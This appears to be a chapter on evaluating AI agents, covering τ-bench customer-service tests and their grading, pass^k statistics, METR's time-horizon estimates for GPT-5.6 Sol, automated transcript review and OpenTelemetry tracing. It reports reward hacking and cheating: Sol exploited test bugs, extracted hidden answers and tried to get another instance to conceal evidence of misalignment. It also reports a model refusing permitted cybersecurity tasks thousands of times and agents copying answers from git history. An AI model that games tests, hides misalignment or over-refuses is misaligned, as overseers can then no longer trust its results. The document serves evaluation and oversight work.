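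Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but its own experiment suggests that they will do this poorly if the important request arrives after 50 routine ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap still suggests that agents should ask for approval only for a few consequential decisions and show their likely effects. Deleting Lemkin's database would have been one of those decisions, although a separate development database would have protected his records even if he had clicked "approve".

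## A customer-service agent tested on τ-bench

Replit's agent made its mistakes on a real company's records. Developers can find many such mistakes earlier by testing an agent on an invented company's database, which they reset after every attempt. τ-bench ("tau-bench") does this for customer service. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 with two invented businesses, a shop and an airline.

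### A policy, a database, tools and a customer

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives a company policy with its instructions. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, for example, while the airline's sets a free baggage allowance for each combination of membership tier and cabin. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The airline's contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read or change these records only through tools. It has 15 tools for the shop, including 7 that change the database, and 13 for the airline, including 6 that do.

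A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. Its prompt, which the agent never receives, describes who the customer is and what they want. The simulated customer receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls or their results. The conversation usually ends when the simulated customer generates a stop marker.

The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, the agent gets an error if it tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules are only instructions, as Lemkin's code freeze was. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. The test can therefore measure how often an agent breaks a rule when nothing prevents it.

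In Anthropic's eval terminology, a task is one test with fixed inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader scores some aspect of the trial. In τ-bench, the outcome is the contents of the database when the trial ends. The original version has 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

### One exchange, from request to grade

In one of the shop's tasks, the simulated customer is Yusuf Rossi. He has received an order of five items and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. Yao and colleagues publish the full transcript of a trial with GPT-4o as the agent.

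Rossi mentions a couple of exchanges, gives his name and postcode, and describes the keyboard first. The agent looks up the order, whose status is "delivered", and then the shop's keyboards. Nothing in stock has every feature he wants, so he accepts one without a backlight and confirms the exchange. The agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. The tool changes the order's status to "exchange requested", and the agent tells Rossi the exchange has gone through.

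Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets his confirmation and calls the tool again. The tool returns "Error: non-delivered order cannot be exchanged", because the first exchange changed the order's status. The agent passes the case to a human with a note that the status is "delivered", although the tool's earlier result had shown the new status.

For this situation, the policy required the agent to collect all the items before calling the exchange tool, which works only once per order, and to remind the customer to check that the list was complete.

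A grader made of ordinary code compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For Rossi's order, the two look like this:

| Field | Expected | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Status | exchange requested | exchange requested |
| Items to exchange | keyboard, thermostat | keyboard |
| Replacements | new keyboard, new thermostat | new keyboard |
| Price difference | −$16.63 | −$3.17 |

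The trial fails. A grader that checked only the order's status would have passed it.

The full score for a trial is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the databases match exactly and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. Rossi's task requires none. In another task, a customer wants to know how much she would save in each of two ways, and the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". If either factor is 0, so is the score.

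Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, but it would be hard to award here. Completing half the request used up the only exchange the order allowed, so Rossi is arguably worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

### Why "your flight is booked" proves little

In τ-bench, the agent's messages go to the customer and its tool calls go to the database. Writing "Your flight has been booked" doesn't create a reservation, so the message is no better as evidence than Codex's claim to have added a diagram. A grader has to check the reservations database to find out whether the reservation exists.

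The agent also has to record the right exchange. In another published trial, Mei Kovacs wants to exchange a desk lamp of medium brightness for a dimmer one. The agent offers her two lamps, and she picks the one that is also of medium brightness. The agent then correctly tells her that the exchange request succeeded, but the new lamp is no dimmer than the old one. Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's failure, though the simulated customer could have noticed the brightness in the description. In this trial GPT-4o did explain the rule about one exchange per order, which it had overlooked with Rossi.

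### Graders made of code, models and people

Code can compare two databases quickly and with little compute, and it gives the same result every time. It is less suited to judging language. For example, a search for "54.04" would reject a message that gave the amount as "54 dollars and 4 cents".

A model can grade the conversation if it receives the transcript, the policy and a list of criteria. In Rossi's trial it could look for the missing reminder and the incorrect note to the human colleague, which the database comparison can't detect. But a model grader costs more than code, and its verdicts can vary between runs or be wrong. Expert human graders usually set the standard for judging other graders, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore advises using code where possible, models where code isn't enough, and people mainly to check the other graders.

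Calibrating a model grader means measuring how well it agrees with people and then dealing with the disagreements. This starts with clear criteria. If two experts apply the criterion "the agent was helpful" to the same transcript and reach different verdicts, the model has no standard to match. Experts should disagree less over "the agent listed the details of the change and received a yes before making it".

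The experts and the model then grade the same transcripts separately. Someone reads the cases where they disagree and corrects the criteria, the model's instructions or occasionally an expert's mistake. The developers then need to test the revised grader on new transcripts, since good agreement on the old ones might only mean that they had fitted it to those cases. Anthropic also suggests allowing the model to answer "Unknown", so that it doesn't have to invent a verdict when the transcript lacks the evidence. Once the grader is reliable, occasional human checks are enough.

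A grader's overall rate of agreement with experts can be misleading. Suppose experts find that the agent changed something without permission in 10 of 100 transcripts. A grader that passes all 100 agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no violations. The developers therefore need to count missed violations and false alarms separately.

### When the path matters as well as the result

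Anthropic found it too rigid to grade agents by requiring the same tool calls in the same order as a reference solution, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't thought of. Rossi's agent could have looked up thermostats before keyboards, or identified him by e-mail, and still left the database in the right state. His task specifies only one expected change to the database, a single exchange containing both items.

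*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured which deviations from a reference solution were associated with failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changed the database reduced the odds of success by 96%. Each extra or missing call of any other kind reduced them by 19%, and for GPT-5 this second effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference is partly due to the grading method, which compares databases and ignores calls that only read them. But it suggests that an agent can usually look up information in its own way and still complete the task.

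As with the refund for the broken kettle, a correct result doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. Both policies require the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before making a change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader would pass an agent that skips this step. The grader would also pass an agent that gives one customer's address to another.

Violations of this kind may be common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 read τ-bench transcripts from three agents and check whether the agents' actions followed the policy and their statements matched the policy and the tool results. Between 27% and 78% of the trials that τ-bench had scored as successes contained at least one violation. Counting those trials as failures lowered the share of tasks that the agents passed in all four trials from 18–58% to 2–24%, depending on the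 model and the domain.

These figures rely heavily on the judgement of GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand. They call a success "corrupt" for an unanswered question as well as for a breach of company policy, so the corrupt successes vary in seriousness.

Code can also check the steps an agent takes, if it tests for particular rules instead of one fixed sequence. A rule such as "no change before the customer confirms" lets the agent do everything else in any order. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a system that generates checks on the steps of a run. Six models attempted its 285 tasks five times each, and none followed the required procedures at a very high rate. One Qwen3.6 model never changed the database prematurely in the airline and retail domains, which may explain why it did best there.

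### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, because both the agent's wording and the customer's vary. Two measures summarise repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do. Pass^k suits customer service, where each customer normally gets one attempt, while pass@k suits a coding tool that can generate several solutions and test them.

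If every trial of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With a success rate of 75% and three trials, pass@3 is $1 - 0.25^3$, or 98%, and pass^3 is $0.75^3$, or 42%.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers estimate both measures from $n$ trials with $c$ successes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

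Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials from $n$. The first formula gives the share of these groups of $k$ trials that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in three trials out of four. There are four ways to choose three of the trials. All four groups contain a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Only one group leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%.

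Those numbers differ from 42% and 98% because four trials are very few, but the estimators are right on average. If the true rate is 75%, the estimates of pass^3 will average 42% over many repeats of the four-trial experiment. Cubing the observed success rate would give an average of 52%, because an overestimate of the rate raises the cube more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

For a whole benchmark, researchers calculate the measure for each task and then take the mean. The order matters, as a benchmark with only two tasks shows:

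| Success rates of the two tasks | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 100% and 50% | 75% | 94% | 56% |

In the second row, pass^3 is the mean of $1^3$ and $0.5^3$, which is 56%. The agent always succeeds on one task and half the time on the other, but the average score doesn't show this difference.

Real results have the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of trials on the shop's tasks in 2024. If it had succeeded at that rate on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues report just under 25%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

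Pass^k measures success on repeats of the same request, not across customers whose requests may differ. If three customers each bring one of the two tasks at random, the agent has a 42% chance of serving all three correctly in both rows of the table.

### From 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models in the original tests. On average, it completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, compared with 20.0% and 10.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of 36 sampled shop failures that were the agent's fault, just over half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. In a quarter, the agent made a wrong decision like the one in Rossi's trial, and in the rest it completed only part of the request.

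Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its shop score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. GPT-4o apparently needed only common sense for most of the shop tasks it solved, so the shop score was a weak measure of whether it followed rules.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools. For example, the agent might have to ask a customer to turn off airplane mode, and the simulated customer then changes that setting on a simulated phone. GPT-4.1 scored 74% for the shop, 56% for the airline and 34% for telecom. When the agent could operate the phone itself, with no customer involved, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer.

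In March 2026 Sierra released a third version. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a bank with 698 internal documents, some of which mention tools that the agent has to discover by reading. The best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, solved about 25% of the bank's tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the right documents.

The same release included tests of agents that talk to customers by voice. On the older kinds of task, text agents with reasoning reached about 85%, while voice agents scored 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. The voice figures may already be out of date, since Barres wrote in May that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models without reasoning.

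Anthropic distinguishes capability evals from regression evals. A capability eval measures what an agent can do and should start with a low pass rate, as the bank's tasks do. A regression eval checks that the agent can still do what it did before and should have a pass rate near 100%. Developers can move tasks from capability evals to regression evals as agents master them, and τ-bench's older tasks may be making this move. Pass^k is the better measure for regression evals. If an agent's success rate on a task falls from 100% to 75%, pass@3 falls by only about 2 percentage points, while pass^3 falls by about 58.

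### Faulty tasks, faulty customers and their repair

An agent that follows the policy cannot score 100% if some tasks expect actions that break it. Cuadron and colleagues found a retail task whose expected action was to exchange an item for the same item, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the expected action was to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and the customer wanted neither.

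The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and dates already in the past. The best agent on that page scores 58.8%. The other 26 tasks make up only 52% of the total, so some of its score must come from faulty tasks. Where a task's answer key contradicts the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking a rule.

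Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench for a different reason. Anthropic reports that the model found a loophole in the policy and a solution that Anthropic considers better for the customer than the expected one. The airline policy that Yao and colleagues published contains a loophole of this kind. Customers can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can move the ticket to another cabin, where flight changes are allowed. An agent could therefore upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The policy permits each step, but a grader that accepts only one final database would reject the result. The airline might reject it too, if it meant basic economy to be inflexible, so whether the solution is better depends on whose interests the agent should serve.

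An agent can also get credit for doing nothing. If the right response is to refuse a request, the expected database is the same as the starting one. In the certificate task, the corrected solution only looks up the customer's details, so an agent that answered every message with an apology would also leave the database in the expected state. Tests still need requests that an agent should refuse, just as a research agent's eval needs questions that don't call for a search. Developers can run an agent that does nothing to find out how many tasks it passes. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues check that each generated task stays unsolved until every step of the solution has run.

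The simulated customers also make mistakes. In a manual review of conversations from τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations. Most were harmless, but 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations contained an error that made the task impossible. Pass^k magnifies this problem, so if 13% of airline trials fail at random because of the customer, even a perfect agent will have a pass^4 of $0.87^4$, or 57%. Cao and colleagues found that quirks of the simulated customer also produced accidental successes.

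The telecom customers were more reliable, with errors in 16% of conversations and critical errors in 6%. Barres and colleagues credit the customers' tools, which limit what the customers can do and report the actual state of the phone. The researchers had not yet given customers such tools in the older domains. In the voice tests, *τ-Voice* attributes 79% to 90% of failures to the agent and the rest to other causes.

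Several groups have repaired the tasks. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon released corrected shop and airline tasks as τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL offers a version of the airline test with only the 26 sound tasks. For the third version, Sierra adopted many of Amazon's corrections and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic. That version has more than 75 fixes, according to EvalScope's *τ³-bench* documentation. Some of the improvement in scores since 2024 may therefore come from better tasks, so an old model and a new one can be compared fairly only on the same version.

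## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three results

A τ-bench trial can pass even though the agent broke a rule, so whoever reports the score has to decide whether to count that trial. METR (2026) faced a similar decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of its software tasks. The same runs gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

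### How METR measures a time horizon

As in METR's comparison of harnesses, the time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. The suite used for Sol comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and has 228 tasks, which take humans anything from a second to more than 20 hours. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

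$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The researchers find the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. They give each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that near-copies don't dominate. To get an interval, they repeatedly resample the families, tasks and attempts, and refit the curve.

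Because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. METR (2026) demonstrates this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

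The evidence on long tasks is thin. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed humans on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026, no task in the suite took more than 30 hours. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done well on a few public research tasks.

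A horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite, which are mostly software and research. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision.

### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

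A pass obtained this way scores the same as an honest one. The post doesn't explain how METR detected the cheating, but its examples describe what Sol submitted and which code it extracted, details that only a record of the run contains. The evaluators also had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it generates before acting.

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task eight times. It passes twice honestly, fails three times honestly and passes three times by cheating. If we fix $\beta$ at 1 and use only this task, a success rate of $S$ gives a horizon of $20 \times S/(1-S)$ hours. The table shows this invented case beside the real estimates for Sol.

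| Treatment of cheating | Success rate, invented task | Horizon, invented task | Horizon, Sol | 95% interval, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 2 of 8 | 6.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 2 of 5 | 13.3 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 5 of 8 | 33.3 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

A shallower curve spreads the estimates further apart. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the three invented horizons would be 2.2, 8.9 and 55.6 hours.

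METR's standard method counts a run with cheating as a failure. This measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without cheating.

If cheating counts as success, the test measures whether the model can pass by any means. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is about nine times the length of the longest task in the March suite, so it comes from extending the curve far past any tested task.

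Discarding the runs with cheating would favour the model if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, because runs it would otherwise have failed would be left out. It also removes a task entirely when all eight attempts involve cheating, which happened to several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That comparison depends on how much cheating the evaluators caught, because a cheating attempt they missed counts as a success even under the strict method.

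METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

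### Cheating rates depend on the test

Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. The harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect such rates, according to the post.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives this some support. Its researchers planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and had seven agents attempt them. Model judges classified 57% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent improved its score illegitimately. Rates for individual agents ranged from 21% to 76%. Adding a rule to the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38%, but the average across all agents fell only from 60% to 54%. One of the two judges was GPT-5.4 itself. The rates are also a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary evals, because the researchers planted the shortcuts.

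Evaluators don't agree on what to count as cheating either. *BenchShield* (2026), which draws on more than 31,000 agent runs, notes that benchmarks differ in how they treat failed exploits, minor breaches of a constraint, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. An agent that tries to read the hidden tests, fails, and then solves the task properly might be marked as cheating on one benchmark and as successful on another.

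METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so overt, since people could detect and report it. If a future model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by Sol to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### When the test was at fault

Scores can also mislead when an agent has done nothing wrong. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the increase to repairs to the test and a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the leaderboard's team, reports that moving the model from the team's harness to Claude Code raised the score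 to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The change of harness therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

The benchmark's developers had tried to grade leniently by running each task three times and accepting any answer within a range calculated from the results. But when all three runs gave the same number, the range left no room for rounding. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some questions were also ambiguous. After Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the problems, the team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand. They accepted its answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth whose data had gone offline. The faults had been much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%.

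The new harness didn't help every model, since Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the old one. Checking only the answers that a grader rejected can raise a score but never lower it, so a full correction would also have to check the answers the grader accepted.

METR's suite once penalised models for following instructions. According to Anthropic, several tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so a model that stopped at the target failed while one that ignored it could pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That bug affected HCAST, the source of most of METR's tasks, and may be the same fault.

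In a third case, a defect in the harness made a new model's improvement look much larger than it was. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic found that the model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis eval. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, he read the transcripts and saw that the new model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database returns, to its queries. This reasonable habit happened to avoid the defect. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

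Unlike Sol, the new model hadn't exploited anything, so a search for cheating would probably have found nothing. Buleandra found the cause by comparing what the two models did.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

One person can compare two models' transcripts on a small eval, but large test programmes produce far more text than anyone can read. The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In these tasks, an agent has to find and submit a hidden string called a flag. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts, then used what they noticed to decide what to count and search for more widely.

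They found the most serious fault by counting messages. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered its refusal through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness treated each refusal as a wrong answer and prompted the model to continue. The pass rate did not distinguish these attempts from real failures, so it was weak evidence of whether the model could do the tasks.

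To find vaguer behaviour, such as giving up politely, the institute had GPT-4.1 read messages one at a time and report whether each contained a particular statement. This was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, though probably less because successful attempts tend to be shorter. The researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's verdicts, so they have no error rate for it.

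*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Its researchers used a tool called Docent, in which language models search the logs for specified behaviour. They found that an agent in τ-bench's official code had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. They had already evaluated this agent and had to remove it from their analysis. They also checked a sample of the logs that Docent flagged. This can reveal false alarms, but finding what Docent missed would also require reading logs it didn't flag.

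Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for faults in benchmarks. In the easy and medium versions of CORE-Bench, the answers were often visible in the code. One task was to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting script without running any of the scripts. Opus 4.5's 95% score was on the hard version, so this doesn't directly undermine it, but a check of rejected answers would miss this kind of false pass.

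Some of the issues that agents had to resolve in SWE-bench Verified already contained the correct patch word for word, and some agents copied the human fix from the project's git history. Other tasks rejected reasonable fixes for not meeting requirements that the issue never mentioned, such as a directory name. Even a solution that passes legitimately may not be good enough for a real project. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench.

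### How often model reviewers are wrong

Mohl and colleagues compared the two reviewers with human labels. Sensitivity is the share of faulty transcripts that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it does not flag.

| Fault | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
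| Answer format unclear | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools or environment | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

Even a test with high specificity produces many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts involve broken tools. GPT-5.4 would flag about 22 of them and about 107 transcripts without broken tools, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A person would have to read about 129 transcripts instead of all 1,000, but would miss about eight faults.

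These rates are uncertain. There were few verified faults, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to broken tools runs from 42% to 100%. The human graders could see the models' verdicts while they labelled the test transcripts, which may have inflated the agreement between them. People also miss things in long transcripts, and Mohl and colleagues warn that their labels may contain undetected errors.

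Some of the reviewers' mistakes came from missing context. They flagged nearly every run of CVE-Bench for improper access to answers, although the purpose of that benchmark is to break into software. They also treated missing Python packages in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing them is part of the task. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise giving a reviewer the agent's full instructions before asking whether the agent cheated.

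Kirgis and colleagues also discuss the objection that model reviewers need to be evaluated too. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reviewer. The table's figures support this when GPT-5.4 checks for guessable answers, but hardly at all when Sonnet 4.6 checks for broken tools.

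An imperfect reviewer can still help to show that a fault is rare. If 5% of transcripts are faulty and a reviewer catches a share $s$ of them, the chance of finding no faults in $n$ transcripts is

$$(1 - 0.05s)^n$$

This probability falls below 5% after about 75 transcripts for a person who catches 80% of cases, and after about 120 for a model that catches half. Finding nothing in that many transcripts is good evidence that the true rate is under 5%, provided the assumed catch rate is right. Mohl and colleagues used these figures to plan their samples.

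Sol's time horizon score depends on a verdict for every attempt, so an estimate of how common cheating was would not have been enough to measure it. In the invented 20-hour task, missing one of the three cheating runs would raise the strict estimate from 6.7 hours to 12.

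## A support agent's run recorded as an OpenTelemetry trace

METR ran Sol on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A company whose agent serves thousands of customers a day has no answer key for their requests, and its staff can't read every transcript. The company can instead use traces, which break each run into timed operations that software can search and count.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. It covers how programs record and send data, but leaves storage and display to other products. A company can therefore change its monitoring supplier without rewriting its recording code.

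OpenTelemetry already had standard names for operations such as web requests and database queries, but these don't describe a model call. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry formed a group in April 2024 to write conventions that name generative AI operations and their details. The group began with model calls and later added agents, MCP tool calls, message content and quality checks.

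### One run as a tree of spans

Suppose a customer of the shop in the earlier refund example orders a kettle for $45 and a toaster for $30, and pays $5 for delivery. The kettle arrives broken. The shop's policy is to refund the price of the damaged item, so the customer should get back $45. The agent looks up the order, retrieves the policy, refunds $80 and reports that the kettle refund has gone through.

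With shortened identifiers and an invented model name, the trace might look like this:

```
trace 5b8e    conversation conv_204

ID  Parent  Span                           Start   Length  Tokens in/out
01  -       invoke_agent refund_assistant  0.00 s  7.30 s  9,950 / 190
02  01        chat model-a                 0.02    1.20    1,900 / 40
03  01        execute_tool get_order       1.25    0.15
04  01        chat model-a                 1.42    1.10    2,150 / 35
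05  01        execute_tool search_policy   2.55    0.42
06  05          retrieval refund_policies  2.58    0.35
07  01        chat model-a                 3.00    1.90    2,900 / 60
08  01        execute_tool issue_refund    4.95    0.65
09  01        chat model-a                 5.65    1.60    3,000 / 55

error.type: absent from all nine spans
```

Each line is a span. The parent column gives the span that contains it, so the policy search (05) contains the database retrieval (06). All nine spans share a trace identifier. If the customer writes again, the new run will have a different trace identifier but can keep the same conversation identifier. Details such as token counts are attributes, which are named fields on a span.

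OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the same structure with VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. When the article appeared in May 2026, products differed in their OpenTelemetry support. Codex exported log events and metrics, while Claude Code's traces were still in beta.

The shop can learn from this trace without any message text. The four model calls took 5.80 of the 7.30 seconds, so a faster database would barely shorten the customer's wait. The shop can also estimate from the token counts how much text the policy search returned. Call 04 had 2,150 input tokens and 35 output tokens, and call 07 had 2,900 input tokens, so the search added about 715 tokens.

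The top span contains the token total for the whole run, so adding up all nine spans would count every token twice. The input figures should include tokens read from the cache, which cost less, so multiplying those figures by the ordinary price would overstate the bill.

### Finding the wrong step

The tree doesn't contain the amount of the refund. If the shop has chosen to record content, the relevant spans also have these fields, abridged here:

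```
03 execute_tool get_order
   arguments  {"order_id": "4471"}
   result     {"kettle": 45.00, "toaster": 30.00,
               "delivery": 5.00, "total": 80.00}

06 retrieval refund_policies
   documents  [{"id": "damaged-goods-v7", "score": 0.91}]

08 execute_tool issue_refund
   arguments  {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 80.00}
   result     {"status": "accepted"}
```

The easiest way to find the fault is to work backwards from the payment. The refund tool paid $80 because the model had requested $80 in span 07. The input to that model call included the order and the policy text, so the model had both the kettle's price and the rule for using it. The model call was therefore the first wrong step. The refund tool worked correctly, and the final message only repeated the mistake.

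Other faults could have produced the same tree, with nearly the same times and token counts:

| Recorded content | Faulty span | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct price and policy, but a request for $80 | 07, model call | Have code calculate the amount |
| An old policy that refunds the whole order | 06, retrieval | Remove the old policy from the search index |
| A kettle price of $80 | 03, order lookup | Correct the order record or the lookup tool |
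| A request for $45, but a payment of $80 | 08, refund tool | Fix the tool's code |

A developer without the content could easily fix the wrong part. Even with the content, the trace doesn't show why the model chose the total. The refund tool's definition may have described `amount` too vaguely. The developer could test this by rewriting the description and running the case again several times.

### Why the dashboard looks healthy

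A typical dashboard charts errors, delays and token use. The conventions provide metrics for model call duration and token counts, and `error.type` identifies failed operations. In this run, no operation failed, every model call took less than two seconds and the token counts were unremarkable. If the agent overpaid 20 of 1,000 refunds in a day this way, the error rate would still be 0%.

An error on the dashboard doesn't prove that a customer got the wrong result. If the order lookup had timed out and the model had requested it again, the trace would contain an error even if the refund was correct.

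To catch the $35 overpayment, the shop has to compare the refund with the price of the damaged item. A rule that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid would pass this run, because the customer paid exactly $80.

Code can make this comparison only if it has a record of which item was damaged, and so far only the customer's message contains that information. The shop could make the refund tool require an item identifier as well as an amount. The tool could then look up the price and reject a request for $80, which would turn the policy into a constraint. A separate check on the payments database would still be useful for catching bugs in the tool. A model grader could read the conversation to assess refunds that need judgement.

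The shop can store the result of such a check with the trace. According to Greptime, version 1.38 of the conventions added an event for evaluation results, so the shop could chart the share of refunds that failed the check next to its error rate.

### Required and opt-in fields

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field a requirement level. Some fields are required only under certain conditions, such as `error.type` when an operation fails. The table lists the main fields in the April 2026 version.

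| Level | Model call | Retrieval | Tool execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation, provider | Operation | Operation |
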